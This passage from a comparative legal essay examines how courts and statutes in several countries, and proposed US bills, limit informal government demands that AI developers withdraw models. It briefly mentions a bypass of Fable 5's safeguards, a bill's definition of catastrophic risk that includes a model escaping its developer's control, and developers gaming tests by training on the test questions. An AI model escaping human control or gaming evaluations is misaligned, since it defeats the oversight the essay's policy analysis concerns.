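Britain has no statute like Japan's, so the limits come from judges. The leading case on unpublished policy is *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011). From April 2006 to September 2008, the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners while they waited for deportation, but officials followed a secret policy that did roughly the opposite, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had detained two men unlawfully. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy* (2011) quotes a description of the practice as a "serious abuse of power".

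British officials must follow their published policy unless they have a good reason not to, and they cannot justify a decision with a secret policy that contradicts it. The Court soon confirmed the duty to follow published policy in Kambadzi, according to Knights's *Case Comment* (2011). Officials do not have to publish every policy, but according to Law Gazette's *Damages*, they must publish what an affected person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before a decision. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that national security could be a compelling reason to keep some policies secret.

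The two men each received £1 because they had criminal convictions and the Home Office would have detained them under its published policy anyway. A developer could similarly win its case and recover almost nothing if the government would have lawfully restricted its model in any event.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its release, relies on developers' agreement and has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a launch. If a developer refuses its request for a model, there is no decision for a judge to overturn. But if ministers had announced that testing was voluntary while officials privately decided to refuse export licences to any developer that declined, a developer refused a licence on that ground would have a strong claim under Lumba.

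An older case about television licences is closer to the American events of June 2026. In 1975 the Home Office raised the price of a colour licence from £12 to £18. Andrew Congreve was one of thousands who renewed early at the old price. The Home Office threatened to use its statutory power to revoke their licences unless they paid another £6. In Congreve v Home Office, the Court of Appeal held that officials could not use that power to extract money they had no right to demand. A British developer could make the same argument if officials imposed an export control because the developer had refused a voluntary request. The developer would have to prove that this was the reason, and the government would surely say it was worried about the model.

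The doctrine of legitimate expectation covers what a company may expect of the government. It gives a developer some protection if officials have made a clear and unqualified promise or followed a settled practice. In *ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life and then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. If a minister wrote that declining a test would never count against a developer, a court might hold the government to that too. Raising no objection to a launch date, as officials reportedly did with Fable 5, would not amount to a promise.

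National security can defeat even a good claim of this kind. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, without consulting them. The House of Lords accepted that long practice would normally have entitled staff to consultation. It still ruled for the government, which had produced evidence that consultation might have provoked strikes and disrupted intelligence work. British judges also defer to the government on security, but the Lords required evidence that security was the actual reason for not consulting.

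### The European Union: unpublished rules and the right to be heard

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his cabin bag. He boarded anyway, and they made him leave the aircraft. The list of banned items was in an annex to an EU regulation, and the EU had deliberately not published the annex. In Heinrich (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals, even though it dealt with airport security.

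A developer could therefore ignore a binding EU threshold for frontier models if the threshold were secret. But the ruling covers only general rules. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to one company takes effect when the company is notified, without publication. A European version of Lutnick's letter would not be invalid just because it was private.

The right to be heard limits private decisions better. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them, along with access to their file and a statement of reasons. Courts apply similar principles to national authorities when they carry out EU law. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. The Council of the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, over alleged links to terrorism. In Kadi (2008), the Court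 accepted that the Council could freeze them without warning, since he might otherwise have moved the money. But the Council had to give its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. It had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so the Court annulled the measure as far as it concerned him.

The AI Act combines written duties with informal cooperation. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission some other adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign. The consequences of refusing are mild, and the Commission announced them beforehand in its guidelines: companies outside the code may get more requests for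 information and for access to their models.

Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Although this is called a request, a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It may hold a "structured dialogue" first, and if the developer offers commitments on systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. This is close to how Anthropic settled in June, except that the Commission's power to make commitments binding is written into the act. Developers also have procedural rights under the act, normally including at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases.

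European regulators also use informal pressure. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to delay training its language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, though it called the request disappointing, and it also held back its AI assistant in Europe. The commission could have tried to forbid the training under data-protection law, but it issued no order and described the delay as Meta's decision. Meta started the training about a year later, with changes that included clearer notices and an easier objection form. Meta's delay resembles OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, except that Meta knew which law the regulator would have used.

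### India's permission requirement of March 2024

India briefly put a licensing demand in writing. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told internet platforms that they needed the government's explicit permission before offering any "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users, and that such models needed a label warning that their answers might be wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

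The ministry cited the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules for intermediaries, the platforms that carry other people's content. Neither required permission to release an AI model, so releasing one without it would not in itself have broken the law. But the rules imposed general duties of care, and a platform that breaches them can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The ministry also reminded companies that breaking the act or rules could lead to prosecution. A cautious company could easily have read the permission requirement as part of the law.

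Indian start-ups and investors protested. The junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that only large platforms would need permission, a limit that did not appear in the advisory. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement.

No court ruled on the first version. A challenger could have relied on Bijoe Emmanuel v State of Kerala (1986), about three children whose school expelled them for not singing the national anthem. The Supreme Court held that departmental circulars without statutory force could not restrict fundamental rights. A foreign developer such as Google would have had more trouble with this argument than an Indian start-up, because the Constitution guarantees freedom of expression and the freedom to carry on a business only to citizens. The Karnataka High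 Court applied this limit to X, the social media company, in 2025.

The ministry backed down in two weeks, faster than most courts could have acted. Because its demand was in writing, critics could quote it and point out that the ministry had no power to require permission. This would have been much harder with a demand made by telephone.

### China's summonses and filing rules

China does publish rules for AI companies. Since August 2023, developers have had to complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the services they offer to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

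Officials supplement these rules with *yuetan*, a summons to a meeting at which they criticise a company and tell it what to change. The Cybersecurity Law gives the practice some legal basis. It lets senior regulators summon a company's head when they find a significant security risk and requires the company to correct the problem, but largely leaves officials to decide what the correction must involve. In the best-known AI example, the Cyberspace Administration announced in July 2025 that it had summoned Nvidia, a foreign company, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

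China's 2026 campaign against AI misuse mixed published and unpublished demands. In its first phase, which began in April, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, partly for failing to file their models. Guangdong's regulators used summonses and disciplinary measures, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which does not name the companies they summoned. In September, regulators said they had pressed the providers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the country's main chatbots, to inspect themselves and block more content harmful to minors, as 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that authorities in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their content-review systems and authorities in Shanghai pushed for internal audits. The published rules give the general aim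 of these instructions but do not specify how much a company must do to satisfy them.

Export policy offers a closer parallel to the order against Anthropic. In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai privately about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people, reports that officials had not decided the scope of any limits or whether to impose them. The meetings may have been ordinary consultation before a rule, but a company that had heard officials discuss such limits would think carefully before selling its next model abroad.

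China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids officials to base a penalty on an unpublished provision and gives the accused a right to respond. But these protections apply only once officials propose a formal penalty. Under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, companies cannot sue over administrative guidance. Developers also have little reason to sue over a filing if they want their next one accepted.

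### One telephone call in five systems

Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot in all five places. An official phones its office in each capital one morning, says somebody has bypassed the safeguards, and asks the company to withdraw the model by that evening. The developer asks for the evidence in writing and keeps the model online.

| System | May the developer refuse the call? | Right to the request in writing | What officials could do next |
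|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, and officials may not penalise it for refusing | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Investigate and advise; give orders if the planned bill passes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No general right | Use another power, but only for that power's proper purpose |
| European Union | Yes, until the Commission makes a formal request | For the formal request, not the call | Require withdrawal under the AI Act, and fine the developer if it ignores this |
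| India | Yes | No general right | Block the service on security grounds, or dispute its protection from liability |
| China | In theory | No general right | Summon its managers, then suspend the service or impose a penalty |

In Beijing, the developer would probably withdraw the model within hours. It could demand a published basis for a fine, but officials might never need to impose one.

The Indian office could refuse the call more confidently because the ministry has already dropped one permission requirement that had no basis in statute. It would face greater risk if officials invoked section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block online content for reasons such as national security. In an emergency, officials can block content before hearing from the company. The rules also require confidentiality, so the developer might have trouble getting a copy of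 the order.

Under English law, missing the 6 pm deadline would have no automatic legal consequence. If ministers then restricted exports of the model, the developer could ask for an urgent hearing and argue, as Congreve did, that they were unlawfully punishing it for refusing. The developer's email asking for evidence would help its case by showing that it had been willing to discuss a real danger.

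During the call, a developer would be best protected in Tokyo. The official would have to explain the request, say who was responsible for it, and supply a written version if asked. Penalising the developer for refusing would be illegal. But the official could still act on the danger under another law, and the developer would find it no easier than in London to prove that the refusal was the real reason for the action. Japan also currently has few powers over AI models, so its safeguards have not been tested in a case where officials badly wanted to stop a release and could do so.

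The developer is best protected in Brussels if officials have such a power and want to use it. The Commission would need to move from the call to a formal measure, give its grounds and normally allow ten working days for a reply. But an official who wanted the model offline by evening would almost certainly claim urgency, and the developer would then get its hearing only after the model was offline.

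## Proposals for a written procedure, and the case for discretion

Urgency is also the best argument American officials have for acting without a published rule. Amazon's chief executive told them about the Fable 5 bypass on a Thursday. If the bypass had exposed Mythos's full hacking abilities, a criminal could have been using them against a hospital by the weekend, and no agency can write a rule that fast. Defenders of discretion can add that AI changes faster than rules do, that developers would game a published threshold, and that some evidence is secret. Each point has some merit, but none requires officials to withhold their reasons from the company.

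### How much procedure an emergency allows

Lutnick put the June restrictions in writing on the day officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, so he had time to add a paragraph explaining what was wrong with the models and what would fix it. The need to act quickly therefore justifies skipping public comment and postponing the hearing, but not leaving out the reasons.

The need for speed does not justify keeping an order in force, either. Congress could let officials act at once on a one-page finding, and make the order lapse after two weeks unless they justified it to someone who had not issued it, such as a judge. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Lutnick first relaxed it, unless officials had justified keeping Fable 5 offline for another four days.

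The argument about changing technology has better evidence. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a "critical" one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If officials took that long to define a dangerous AI model, hardly anyone would still be using the models they described. But this is an argument against detailed thresholds, and procedures go out of date much more slowly. A duty to give reasons works just as well for a model ten times better at hacking. Congress could set the procedure by statute, describe the danger by the harm it might cause, and leave the technical tests to officials who can revise them.

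Training a model to score just below a published threshold is sometimes what the government wants, since removing a dangerous ability makes the model safer. It is a problem when the score falls but the ability remains, for example because the developer trained the model on the test questions. Officials can prevent much of this by keeping the questions secret and changing them often, while still publishing the kinds of harm they test for and telling each developer its own result.

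When the evidence is secret, officials could still give the company an unclassified summary, as the court suggested in Al Haramain, and show a judge the rest in private.

Companies might prefer some informality. If a developer agrees by telephone to fix a flaw over the weekend, its customers don't panic and attackers don't learn that the flaw exists. A law that turned every request into a formal proceeding might push officials to issue orders they now avoid. Congress could let officials keep calling but require them to confirm each request to the company by email within a day, much as Japanese officials must usually put a request in writing if asked. The email could stay confidential, but officials should state in it that the company may refuse, and that they could then restrict the model only by meeting the standard for an emergency order.

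### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original bill, H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The emergency procedure described here comes from the July version.

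Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

- A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent.
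- A **final order** needs a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.

Both kinds of order must state their basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can also challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives a copy of every order. A developer that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

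Forty-five days is a long time for a preliminary determination. An order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order could then have kept the model offline until 25 October before the Secretary needed a new finding. That period could be most of the useful life of a product that competitors may overtake within months.

The standard could also cover risks whose harm is years away. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for the harm from a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide help with certain weapons that is not available publicly, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending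 catastrophic risk", where "present" describes the risk and not the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk, so an official could call the risk imminent. Congress could close this gap by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

The bill also shows how a written definition can become outdated. It uses SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and lets officials raise that number by regulation, but not lower it. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, the Secretary could not use an emergency order against that developer until Congress amended the act.

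### MONITOR, SAFE and the AI Kill Switch Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding duties in its main areas.

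| Bill | What a developer needs before release | Who could stop a model | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A published transparency report, but no approval | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | The government, by withholding approval | Danger, as judged under the licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Testing by government evaluators inside the company, and compliance with government safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, "serious and immediate danger" |

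Hashim and colleagues do not discuss notice, time limits or appeals under MONITOR or SAFE. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" under SAFE but does not describe it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, raises the same questions because it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Such a power protects the public only if officials use it well, and a developer would want to know how long a shutdown could last and who could reverse it.

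Deadlines matter most under MONITOR, because a licensing law keeps a model off sale until officials act, whereas an emergency-order law leaves it on sale unless they do. An overworked or hostile agency could therefore block a release by doing nothing. A deadline after which the developer may go ahead would prevent this, but a weak agency might then let a dangerous model through. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal of this kind, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had to evaluate each model but could not block it, and developers could release if the center ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up. With or without a deadline, Congress would have to spend much more than the center's present $10 million a year.

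The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders under SAFE would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that period, officials could stop a model before most of the standards for judging it existed, which was roughly Anthropic's complaint in June.

No version of these bills was law in early December 2026. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were drafting another bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That month Senator John Kennedy was also preparing a separate kill switch bill,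 and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote.

### June 2026 under two of the bills

FRONTIER and MONITOR would each have changed some of what happened to Fable 5.

| Event in June 2026 | Under FRONTIER (July version) | Under MONITOR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches on 9 June | Lawful without approval | Unlawful without approval |
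| Amazon warns officials | No change | No change |
| Officials ask Anthropic by telephone to withdraw the models | No change | Probably no change |
| Lutnick restricts the models that day | Still possible, but he must state the basis and the conditions for lifting the order | Still possible through export controls, unless the act limits them |
| Anthropic disputes the evidence | It can demand a hearing at which Lutnick must justify the order | Depends on the act's appeal procedure |
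| The restrictions end after 18 days | No change; 18 days is well within the 45-day limit | Depends on the fix officials want |

FRONTIER would have helped Anthropic most on the evening of 12 June. The company would have received a document explaining the danger and what it had to do, so its engineers could have started work on the right problem. Lutnick would not have needed a rule about foreigners to take a product off the American market. He could have suspended the model for everyone, or restricted only its cybersecurity functions so that most customers could keep working. But he would surely have claimed that the danger was too imminent for advance notice, so Anthropic might still have lost its customers that night.

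Amazon's finding probably would not have met the standard. It demonstrated one exploit, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage, though officials could have argued that the same bypass might expose far more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's best evidence was that weaker models could find the same flaws, but the bill excludes risks from already available information only if people can get it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are foundation models, so they would not count. Anthropic could still argue that help from any popular chatbot is already "publicly available" under the bill's main definition. A judge would have to choose between the two provisions, which favor different outcomes.

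The July version also makes emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of the June letter, because Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. He could cite that again and argue that the emergency procedure did not apply. Anthropic would then have to prove that his real concern was catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress has a better solution, which would require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", and perhaps let Congress override the restriction.

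Under MONITOR, Anthropic would have known before 9 June whether it had to wait for the government's consent, instead of having to guess. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, so officials might well have approved the launch, and it would then have been hard for them to call it reckless three days later. But someone can still find a jailbreak after a model is approved, so officials would still have needed a way to respond to Amazon's warning. OpenAI might still have had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6, but the wait would have been a legal requirement that it could have planned for.

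### New powers for the government

In June Anthropic could argue that Congress had never given Commerce power over online models. FRONTIER would end that argument by letting the Secretary stop a model, even one that only Americans use or that its developer uses only internally. A developer would gain the right to reasons, a hearing and judicial review, but would lose its best objection to the order itself.

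The other bills would expand government power further. SAFE would let the regulator require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These may be sensible safety measures, but the government could not impose them through an export licence today.

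Officials could also abuse a lawful licensing power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and denies it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. A statute alone would not prevent such abuse, but published criteria and written reasons would make it easier to prove, because a rejected developer could compare its treatment with its competitor's. The center nonetheless accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

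### What the developers want

Large developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic supports giving a new agency the power to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI wants the existing center to become the government's main testing body but has not addressed whether the center should be able to halt releases. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, to which developers would certify their own models. Meta rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. It offers instead to share partly trained models with the government, which might give officials an earlier warning than a test just before launch.

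On 16 October Politico published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Any law that requires evidence and a hearing makes a release harder to stop than it was in June, so this is not necessarily a fault. It would be a fault if the bill removed existing powers without giving officials a workable replacement. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the kind of order it received, even if it sincerely wants a regulator.

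In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety and consumer groups asked for mandatory standards written by the government rather than companies, and for compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

A licence costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 2 percent of a $1 billion one. A large developer can also sell its older models while it waits for approval, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Established companies often help write the standards too, and could favour the methods they already use. This objection applies to Google's proposal, since developers would certify their own models to a body that the industry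 funds.

The July version of FRONTIER meets part of the objection by adding duties as companies grow. A developer needs a yearly compliance audit only if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It needs continuing outside assessment only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. But the emergency power applies to frontier developers of any size, and a small one would find it harder to pay for lawyers and survive 45 days without sales.

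The unwritten system also favours incumbents, because a company without contacts in the cabinet may not know what officials want. A start-up could at least read a licensing law and budget for it. Meta, one of the largest incumbents, opposes approval before release, which suggests that licensing would not benefit every big company.

The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models, which smaller developers often build on or release. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, officials who fear such a model have to act before its release. This is their best reason to require a licence, but the requirement would heavily burden companies that compete with the incumbents by giving their models away.
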